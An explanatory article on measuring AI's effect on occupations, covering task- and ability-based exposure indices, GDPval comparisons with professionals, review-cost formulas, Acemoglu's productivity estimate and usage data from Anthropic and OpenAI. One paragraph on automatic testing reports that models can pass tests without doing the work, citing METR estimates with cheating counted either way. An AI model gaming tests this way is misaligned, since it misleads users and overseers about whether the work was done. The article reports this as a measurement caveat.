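# Which Jobs AI Affects First: Exposure Studies and AI Usage Data

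## Exposure: which jobs contain tasks that AI could speed up

For about a decade, economists have ranked occupations by how much artificial intelligence is likely to affect them, and AI companies have published their own rankings since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The rankings often disagree, partly because "which jobs does AI affect first?" can mean four different questions. It can mean which jobs contain tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up, which contain tasks that AI does well and cheaply enough to be worth using, in which jobs people actually use it, or which jobs lose workers or stop hiring because of it. These questions can have different answers. For example, software might be able to fill in most of a tax preparer's forms years before most tax preparers buy it, and those who buy it might take on more clients and keep their jobs.

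*Exposure* is the degree to which AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether by helping workers or replacing them. To measure it, researchers take a description of what people in each job do and judge which parts AI could affect.

### The job as a bundle of tasks

Exposure studies nearly always take their job descriptions from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database of about 1,000 occupations. The U.S. Department of Labor builds it from ongoing surveys of workers, with help from occupation experts in some cases, and updates it every year. For each occupation, O\*NET lists tasks, broader activities, skills and abilities. For example, a computer systems engineer's tasks include "monitor system operation to detect potential problems", and an online merchant's include e-mailing customers to confirm that an order has shipped.

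Researchers treated jobs as bundles of tasks before the current AI boom. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by the MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), credits the approach to the economist David Autor and colleagues, who argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks and complement them in analytical and interpersonal ones. The approach is appealing because a technology can transform one task and leave the rest of the job alone. But researchers then have to decide how to combine the results for individual tasks into a result for the whole job, and that decision matters a lot.

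### Scoring abilities: the AIOE

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built one of the most widely used indices, the AI Occupational Exposure score or AIOE, from abilities instead of tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, start with ten applications of AI whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, had tracked. They range from strategy games such as chess to image recognition, translation and language modelling. O\*NET describes every occupation by 52 abilities, among them oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. The authors surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about how closely each application relates to each ability, and turned the answers into a relatedness score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. Adding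 up the ten scores gives the exposure of the ability:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}$$

(The article writes $A_{ij}$, although the sum has already removed $i$.) If all ten applications have a relatedness of 0.5 to some ability, its exposure is 5. The score for occupation $k$ is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

$$\text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

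Here $L_{jk}$ is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance to the occupation. Both come from O\*NET, and each is divided by the top of its scale. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a level of 4.88 out of 7 and an importance of 4.5 out of 5, so its weight is about 0.63. Speed of limb movement has a level of 0, so its weight is 0.

Dividing by the total weight keeps jobs that need many abilities from scoring high just for being broad. Without this division, surgeons would rank third in exposure and physicists fourth, but with it physicists rank 61st and surgeons, who need steady hands as well as reasoning, rank 387th of 774. A final step rescales the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a negative score means only that a job is less exposed than average. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries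 score highest. Dancers score lowest, with roofers and bricklayers not far above them.

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) adapted their earlier index to ChatGPT. They gave language modelling a weight of 1 and the other nine applications a weight of 0, and left everything else unchanged. Telemarketers rank first in the new index, and 14 of the top 20 occupations are post-secondary teachers of subjects such as English, foreign languages, history and law. The top of the list is very different, but across all occupations the new scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones.

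Software jobs rank surprisingly low on this list. Developers of systems software rank 141st, computer programmers 180th, application developers 211th and web developers 222nd, well behind clergy (46th) and door-to-door salespeople (36th). The way the index is built explains much of this. O\*NET classifies programming as a skill, and the index uses only abilities, so the score doesn't account for language models' ability to write code. The relatedness ratings also predate ChatGPT, and the survey defined language modelling as the ability to "model, predict, or mimic human language". The index is probably a poor starting point for learning about programmers in particular.

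### Scoring tasks: alpha, beta and zeta

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, March 2023) introduced the index that most later work builds on. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. The researchers, from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, covering 1,016 occupations, and asked whether a large language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped.

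In the analysis, each task has one of three labels. E1, direct exposure, means a chatbot alone can halve the time the task takes, as with translating a text or writing code to given instructions. E2 means the chatbot alone can't, but software built on top of it could, for instance by searching a company's own documents. E0 means neither could. The raters used a separate label, E3, for tasks that need image capabilities, but the analysis counts these as E2.

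From the labels come three scores for each occupation, which differ only in how much credit an E2 task earns. Alpha gives it nothing, beta gives it half and zeta gives it full credit. Take a job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0:

$$\alpha=\frac{3}{10}=0.3,\qquad \beta=\frac{3+0.5\times4}{10}=0.5,\qquad \zeta=\frac{3+4}{10}=0.7$$

"GPTs are GPTs" uses beta unless it states otherwise. A job in which a chatbot speeds up half the tasks and nothing helps with the rest has a beta of 0.5. So does a job in which a chatbot alone speeds up none of the tasks, but software that has yet to be built could speed up all of them. When the paper describes half of a job's tasks as "exposed" by this score, the job may be of either kind.

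People quote the results of *GPTs are GPTs* in a jumble of units, so it helps to lay them out. These are the figures from the human raters:

| Unit | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: average score over all tasks | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| Workers: share in occupations with half or more of their tasks exposed | 3% | 19% | 49% |
| Occupations: share with half or more of their tasks exposed | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |

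By the beta score, about 80% of US workers are in an occupation with at least 10% of its tasks exposed, the broadest and best-known of the figures. GPT-4, which the paper also used as a rater, rated 14% of tasks as exposed to the model alone and 56% as exposed with added software. The paper therefore reports that about 15% of tasks are directly exposed and 47 to 56% are exposed with added software.

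*Science* published a shorter version of *GPTs are GPTs* in 2024, with different numbers in its abstract. According to the abstract, language models with simple interfaces could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, and including current and likely future software raises that share to just over 46%. These are the two ends of the range, while the earlier 19% is a beta figure. The working paper's figures for the same two ends are 3% and 49% of workers, so the estimates fell only slightly. Most of the apparent drop from 19% to 1.8% comes from reporting a different measure.

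### Where software stands

Programming is associated with much higher exposure here than in the AIOE. Eloundou and colleagues regressed their human-rated scores on the importance of various O\*NET skills, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An occupation at the top of the programming scale has an expected beta 0.62 higher than one at the bottom that is alike in the other skills. This is the largest coefficient of any skill. Writing and reading comprehension have coefficients of 0.47 each, and those for science and critical thinking are negative. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) also treat coding as one of the tasks most exposed to language models.

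Several occupations rank above software developers. In the human ratings, interpreters and translators have the highest alpha (76.5%), followed by survey researchers (75%) and poets, lyricists and creative writers (68.8%). Survey researchers rank first on beta, followed by writers and authors, then interpreters and translators. Fifteen occupations reach 100% on zeta, including mathematicians, tax preparers, and web and digital interface designers, who are the closest of the fifteen to software. In GPT-4's ratings, mathematicians rank first on beta, blockchain engineers second and court reporters third.

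The skill can matter this much even though the job doesn't rank first, because software jobs involve more than writing code. For example, some engineers monitor running systems for problems. The model in the 2023 rubric could take in about 2,000 words and wasn't connected to any other system, so it was presumably not much use by itself for that task. A translator's task, however, is often just to turn one text into another.

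These rankings are also somewhat noisy. Animal scientists make the top five on both alpha and beta. The paper also notes the oddly high exposure of barbers, which it attributes to giving all tasks equal weight regardless of importance.

### How far to trust the labels

The results depend heavily on who did the labelling and how. The human raters were the authors and a group of annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well, but the authors acknowledge that the group was not occupationally diverse. The raters also mostly labelled O\*NET's generic work activities without knowing which occupations these belonged to. For example, online merchants and casino cage workers both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the merchants do it on a computer, while the cage workers hand cash across a counter. A rater who sees only the activity has to give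 both the same label.

GPT-4 did see the task together with the occupation. It and the human raters gave the same label 65.6% of the time on the three-way scale behind beta. They agreed more often on alpha, 80.8% of the time, but this was weaker agreement relative to chance. Only about 15% of tasks are E1, so two raters who assigned that label at random to 15% of tasks would still agree about 75% of the time, compared with about 39% for the three-way scale. The correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings was also lower for alpha (0.22) than for beta (0.59). The humans and GPT-4 therefore roughly agreed on how many tasks a chatbot alone could speed up, but hardly agreed on which ones. When given a slightly reworded rubric, GPT-4 matched its own earlier labels only 76% of the time on beta.

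Exposure scores still vary with the model used, even among newer models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Switching models also changed one county-level employment estimate from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. They also object to having language models rate what language models can do, writing that "the approach is circular" (quoted in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*).

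Another worry is that O\*NET's task lists may leave out what competent workers do without thinking of it as a task, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood or knowing which colleague to ask. Tasks also depend on one another, so speeding up a late one gains little if an earlier one is still slow. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if tasks are a poor representation of how people do most jobs, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

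The labels also date from early 2023 and describe a model that could not look anything up. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a growing gap between what those scores can support and what policy research uses them for. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, used them in estimating AI's effect on productivity. Mouchel and colleagues have since redone the scoring for 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, using seven open-weight models and a rubric that assumes an AI agent able to browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They also gave the models recent news and research, and fitted the combined scores partly to observed use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On beta, market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general pediatricians from just under 0.50 to 0.05.

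Those changes can't be read as three years of AI progress, because the rubric, the models and the prompt all changed at once, and the seven models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The more useful result is that the credit given to E2 tasks determines whether the update finds more or fewer exposed workers than the original. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit, normally half, from none to full and counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. With the 2023 labels, the count is 5.5 million at no credit, 36.2 million at half credit and 74.1 million at full credit. With the new labels, it is higher at no credit (8.6 million) but lower at half credit (30.1 million) and full credit (45 million). They call the credit "a choice that no data can settle". That seems right, at least for a measure of what AI could do, because present data can't establish how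 much a tool that does not exist yet should count today.

In a regression by Eloundou and colleagues, the AIOE's 2018 predecessor did not significantly help predict the task scores, although one would expect it to if both measured the same thing. The regression also included patent-based scores, earlier measures of automation and routine work, and wages. Going from the lowest to the highest ability-based score in the sample changed human-rated beta by about 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that task-based and ability-based approaches give different views of a job.

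The two indices may still be related, since the other measures in the regression may already account for what they share. Rai (2026) finds that both largely capture how cognitive a job is. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, points out that both draw on O\*NET, so they are not independent evidence even where they agree. A newer index, from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), has a correlation with beta of 0.91 to 0.92 over all tasks, but only 0.38 to 0.43 after a filter for physical work. Exposure scores distinguish accountants from roofers well, but they agree much less among desk jobs, where the question of which jobs AI affects first is more interesting.

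Eloundou and colleagues answer some of these criticisms. They expected real time savings to be smaller than their raters estimated, so they set the threshold as high as one half. They treat neither the human labels nor GPT-4's as the truth, and they report that the two sets agree closely when averaged over all the tasks in an occupation. Averaging removes a lot of random error, but it cannot remove a mistake that the human raters and GPT-4 share.

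The paper does not claim to predict when firms will adopt language models or whether jobs will be lost. A high score means that a model could save time on many of a job's tasks, and the people who do that job could then have more work or less. Felten and colleagues take the same position on telemarketers, the occupation at the top of their 2023 list. The telemarketer's exposure score is 1.926 whether a language model listens to the call and suggests what to say next or makes the call itself.

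## Capability and cost: which tasks AI does well enough to be worth using

A task can be exposed to AI and still not be worth giving to it. The AI's work may be worse than a professional's, or it may be good enough but take so long to check that it saves no money. Researchers have studied quality by giving AI models and professionals the same tasks and asking other professionals whose work is better. They know less about cost, and the best-known estimate for the whole economy is the product of a few numbers taken from other studies.

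### The same task, done by a professional and by AI

One of the broadest tests of quality is *GDPval*, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, keeping only those that are mainly digital, meaning at least 60% of their O\*NET tasks involve no physical work. This gave 44 occupations, from software developers and lawyers to concierges and registered nurses.

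Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a set of slides. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. (An appendix table gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, but a median of only 5, so a few very long tasks pull the average up.)

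Another professional from the same occupation grades each public task by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the AI's work at least as good as the expert's. The grading was careful, at over an hour per comparison, but not perfectly blind, since Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

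Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported that, at launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, GPT-5 had 38.8% and GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, had 12.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives higher rates for newer models as of April 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

The models of late 2026 are harder to compare with professionals, because OpenAI stopped including the win-or-tie rate in its main launches. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval result at all. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called this odd, since OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as outperforming humans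 "at most economically valuable work".

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 public tasks, but a panel of AI judges compares the models' work and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models up to November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 25 points, so these three are effectively level. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that model means winning about 82% of comparisons with it, so the figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 84.9%. The newer models are probably further ahead of professionals than GPT-5.5 was, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already 254 points above GPT-5.5 on an earlier version of the ratings.

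### Why the scores can't rank all jobs

Performance varies widely between occupations. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 81% of the time on tasks done by counter and rental clerks and 76% on those done by shipping and inventory clerks. Models also did well on the tasks of sales managers and software developers. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, graders usually preferred the work of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of human developers. Claude's win-or-tie rate was only 17% for industrial engineers and for film and video editors, and 2% for audio and video technicians.

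Each of these figures is based on five tasks. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result. That makes 45 comparisons per occupation, so the technicians' 2% is about one comparison. One of their tasks is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with icons for every amplifier, microphone and monitor, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A model could know a lot about sound equipment and still fail at the drawing. The result covers only a few of the products that technicians make, so it would be risky to conclude that their jobs are safer than those of software developers.

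Win rates also vary by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suspected that neat layouts impress graders even when the content is no better. That may be part of it, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled at formatting and slide layout. But they note that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the type of work.

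GDPval also leaves out most of what makes some jobs hard to hand over to AI. It includes no physical work, so it can't rank roofers or surgeons. It excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each request states what the client wants and where to find the information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where in a file to look or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval doesn't test the work of deciding what to produce, such as the conversation a lawyer often needs to have with a client before deciding to write a brief.

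### What checking costs

In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company said that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. This counts only the time and price of running the model, as the announcement acknowledges. The research paper also works out what happens if an expert gives the task to a model, reviews the result and does the whole task over again if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

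$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the time to review its work, $H$ the time the expert needs alone, and $w$ the probability that the model's work is good enough. On the public tasks $H$ averages 404 minutes and $R$ averages 109. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, so $M$ is about 4.5 minutes, and the paper sets $w$ at 39%. (It defines $w$ as the share of outright wins, but the values it uses are almost identical to the reported win-or-tie rates.) This gives

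$$T=4.5+109+0.61\times404\approx360\text{ minutes}$$

The expert is now only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. The cost advantage shrinks even more, from a factor of 474 to 1.18. With GPT-4o, which succeeds 12.5% of the time, the expert would take about 15% longer than without it. Rearranging the formula shows that the model saves time only if $w$ exceeds $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28% here.

Quality has improved a lot since then. If GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% replaces GPT-5's and everything else stays the same, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, 2.3 times as fast as the expert alone, and the average cost falls from $361 to about $141. Review takes 109 of those 175 minutes, so even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, unless review also became quicker.

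This calculation understates AI's value in one respect, because it assumes that the expert discards all work that loses the comparison. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They also rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The formula doesn't account for the harm such a mistake causes if the reviewer misses it, so it probably overstates AI's value in medicine and law.

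### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

*The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, over ten years through savings like these. It was released as a working paper in 2024 and published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. The estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on those tasks. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 0.5% less.

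Acemoglu starts from the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which imply that AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. For the savings, he averages two early experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people took on writing tasks by about 40%, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant made customer-support agents about 14% more productive. The average is 27%. Since labour accounts for only a little over half of costs, total costs on these tasks fall by about 14.4%. The gain in TFP is therefore

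$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066$$

or 0.66% over the whole ten years, less than 0.07% a year. GDP would rise by more than this, since firms would also invest more, and MIT Sloan gives about 1.1% as a realistic figure.

Acemoglu's calculation applies the same 23% to every exposed task, so it does little to show which jobs AI will affect first. Under that assumption, a tax preparer's forms and a judge's rulings are equally likely to be worth automating. Acemoglu needs a further distinction to tell such tasks apart.

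### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu calls a task *easy to learn* if the link between action and result is simple and success is easy to measure. The paper's examples include verifying the identity of someone locked out of an account and writing common programming subroutines. In a *hard-to-learn* task, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu argues that the early experiments mostly involved easy tasks, so 27% is too high for hard ones. Adjusting for this lowers the ten-year gain from 0.66% to at most 0.53%.

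Software tasks differ in how easy they are to check. A programmer can run a function and see within seconds whether it sorts a list correctly, but no test available today can show whether a program's design will still make sense after three years of changes.

GDPval's formula shows how much automatic checking could matter. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on 39% of attempts, as before, but instant automatic tests replace the 109 minutes of human review. The expert can then let the model try again until the tests pass. At 4.5 minutes per attempt, and with the same chance of success each time, this takes $4.5/0.39$, or about 12 minutes on average. That is about 35 times as fast as the expert working alone. With human review, repeated attempts by the same model make the expert only 1.39 times as fast. Running the model is also inexpensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra costs $7.09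 per task on its index of coding agents, about the price of eight minutes of an expert's time at GDPval's average wage.

The 35-fold figure is an upper limit because it assumes that passing the tests means doing the job, and models can find ways to pass without doing it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes, though METR doesn't regard either number as a robust measurement. A firm that relied on automatic tests alone might count cheating as success and overestimate the model, so it would still need someone to read the code, which is slow.

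Recent benchmark results fit Acemoglu's distinction only loosely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks that tests grade as pass or fail, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, against 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was smaller, from 47.5% to 53.3%, on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the AI's change. That difference would be expected if AI improves faster on tasks graded by tests. But scores also barely rose on DeepSWE, which covers long engineering tasks in real codebases (72.7% to 74.1%), and the benchmarks differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

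GDPval seems to be evidence against a sharp line between easy and hard tasks. Nobody can run a legal brief to see whether it works, but the best win-or-tie rate rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months. One explanation is that experts' judgements can substitute for such a test. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its results improved. If companies can make a task easier to learn by paying professionals to grade attempts, then some tasks are hard partly because nobody has yet paid for that grading. However, the graders judged the brief, not the outcome of the case. An expert's preference is a much weaker guide for work whose quality becomes clear only years later, such as the design of a large software system.

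### Objections to the 0.66%

The most doubtful number in Acemoglu's calculation is the 23%. It comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, that is, of tasks such as inspecting goods by camera. They found that at the costs of the time, businesses would want to automate only 23% of the vision work that AI could do, by wages. A firm that wants such a system often has to pay to have it built, whereas an accountant can subscribe to a chatbot. The share for office work is therefore probably higher, although GPT-5's small advantage after review shows that cheap software doesn't guarantee a profit. If the share were 50% and the other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be

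$$0.199\times0.50\times0.144\approx0.014$$

or 1.4% over ten years. Even if every exposed task were profitable to automate, it would be only 2.9%. To get a much larger number, one has to change the exposed share, the savings, or the method.

The savings also look dated, since the two experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. The GDPval calculation with GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate implies that an expert's costs fall by about 61%, more than twice Acemoglu's 27%. Combining the 61% with the original 23% would give a TFP gain of about 1.5%. Acemoglu answers this kind of objection by arguing that the savings measured so far come from easy tasks and will shrink as AI moves on to harder ones. GDPval's results weaken that argument for well-specified documents, but its results on shortened requests support it for work where the person must first find out what the task is.

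Other critics object to what the calculation leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's list of four ways AI could raise productivity, which include automating more tasks, making workers better at the tasks they keep, and creating new tasks. The 0.66% figure does not include gains from new tasks or from faster scientific research. Acemoglu answers that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing ways to manipulate people online, and that AI is unlikely to have large effects on science within ten years.

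Acemoglu's reply about science looks weaker now than in 2024. GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, a central topic in combinatorics, and a computer then verified it. OpenAI's researchers also use its models to debug systems and run experiments. But a new theorem does not by itself make anything cheaper to produce, and OpenAI notes that its researchers' heavier use of AI does not measure research progress. Acemoglu could be wrong about the speed of science and still be roughly right about productivity by 2034.

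Later estimates that multiply the same kinds of numbers are higher. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, using a larger exposed share than Acemoglu's. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) also uses Hulten's theorem, but takes its time savings from Claude's own estimates for 100,000 conversations, which average about 80% per task. It estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to US labour productivity growth every year for a decade. This gap is too large to be explained by the difference between labour productivity and TFP. Anthropic's estimate assumes that AI use spreads throughout the economy within ten years, and it doesn't separately deduct tasks that aren't profitable to automate. In January 2026, the company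 lowered the estimate to about 1 percentage point after allowing for tasks that Claude fails. The time savings still don't account for the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation ends, which is the largest remaining cost in the GDPval calculation.

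## Usage: what people use AI for, and why coding's share differs between products

Workers who try AI soon learn whether it saves them time, including the time they spend checking its work, so what they keep using it for is a kind of evidence that exposure scores and benchmarks can't provide. The companies that sell AI products hold the largest records of this use. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published studies of how people use their own products. The companies choose which accounts to sample and how to define the categories, their own models classify the conversations, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check the results.

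About a third of recorded Claude use is software work, but only about 4% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 were about programming. Both figures are probably about right, because they cover different people and products and are measured in different units.

### How Anthropic matches conversations to tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, sorts conversations by the O\*NET task they most resemble. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), covers a million conversations from one week in December 2024, all from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. It used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude labels conversations and researchers see only the totals.

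The researchers first asked a small Claude model whether each conversation might involve an occupational task, and dropped those for which it answered no. O\*NET has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for the model to read at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the tasks themselves at the bottom. To label each remaining conversation, Claude picked the best heading at the top, then the best one beneath it, and finally a single task. For example, a request to fix a script might pass through "program and debug computer systems and machinery" and end at a task about modifying software to correct errors.

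Each task's conversations are then split equally among the occupations that list it. If 300 conversations match a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 100.

To test the labels, the researchers checked 150 conversations on which users had sent feedback. They found 95.3% of the labels acceptable at the broadest level of the task hierarchy and 86% at the most specific. About one in seven of these conversations therefore had the wrong task label, but confusing one programming task with another doesn't change coding's total. The results also barely changed when the researchers counted accounts instead of conversations, so a few programmers with many conversations can't explain the large coding share.

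A bigger limitation is that the method identifies the task but not who is asking, so a request for a diet plan counts towards dietitians even if the user isn't one. Even after the filter, 23% of the conversations had nothing to do with work, and Handa and colleagues couldn't see what anyone did with Claude's answers.

### Coding's share of Claude use

Coding is usually measured by the share of conversations that fall under "computer and mathematical" occupations, a group somewhat broader than programming because it includes work such as troubleshooting networks. The group accounted for 37.2% of conversations in the first report, although only 3.4% of US workers have such jobs (Anthropic, 2025). *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) extended the series to August 2025 and added the API, the interface through which other software calls Claude directly. The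 November figures followed in January (Anthropic, 2026) and the February figures in March (Anthropic, 2026).

| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 37.2% | – |
| February–March 2025 | 39.6% | – |
| August 2025 | 36.9% | 44% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 35% | higher than in August |

Coding's share of use on Claude.ai has fallen slightly since its peak, while its share on the API has grown. The March report puts the fall on Claude.ai since August at 18%, but the table shows a fall of about 5%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to Claude Code, its programming agent, which makes up a large share of the sampled API traffic. People who once pasted code into a chat window now have an agent work on the files directly.

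This move also changes what counts as one use. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. One request to fix a login page might therefore produce a dozen records, so the API percentages don't measure how many programmers or jobs are involved.

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a different measure, the main output of each conversation. Code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, made up about a sixth of outputs in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. This figure can't be compared directly with coding's share in February, which was about twice as high, because it counts outputs instead of tasks. If someone asks Claude why a program crashes, the task is debugging but the output is an explanation, the most common type at 17%. The figure also leaves out Claude Code. In the same report, Anthropic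 still described computer and mathematical work as roughly 30% of Claude usage.

### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and it also included the Harvard economist David Deming. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the team categorised nearly a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations for the whole study. The study covers only consumer plans. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* lists exclusions including business, education and API traffic, users under 18 and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

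GPT-5 labelled each message as work-related or not and assigned it to one of 24 topics. It was given up to ten earlier messages for context, but not the user's job or education. The researchers compared its labels with human judgements on a separate set of chats.

Three groups of topics account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). Computer programming accounts for 4.2%. Writing is the most common topic in work messages, at about 40%. In roughly two-thirds of all writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied. Most messages are unrelated to work, and their share rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

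That growth alone can make coding look as if it is in decline. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over the year and other messages 8-fold, which makes about 5.8-fold overall. Technical help, the group that includes programming, fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% over roughly the same period. The number of technical messages must therefore have grown by a factor of about

$$5.8\times\frac{5}{12}\approx2.4$$

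A small share of ChatGPT is also a lot of use. In the paper's opening line, which National Review quotes, 700 million users send about 18 billion messages a week. If 4.2% of those are about programming, the weekly number is

$$0.042\times18\text{ billion}=756\text{ million}$$

With a coding share of 37%, Claude.ai would need about 2 billion messages a week to match ChatGPT's weekly number of programming messages. ChatGPT could easily have had more programming than Claude.ai in 2025, even though programming was a minor use of ChatGPT and the main use of Claude.ai.

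### Why the shares differ

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* compares programming's 4.2% share of all ChatGPT messages, including those about recipes and homework, with its 33% share of work-related Claude conversations. Technical help, which includes programming, makes up about 10% of ChatGPT's work messages. If nearly all of that is programming, counting only work narrows the gap from about eightfold to a little over threefold.

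The studies also define their categories differently: Anthropic's computing group includes work on networks and databases, while OpenAI's topic covers only programming. A student's question about how recursion works might count as a computing task in Anthropic's study but as tutoring, which makes up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, in OpenAI's.

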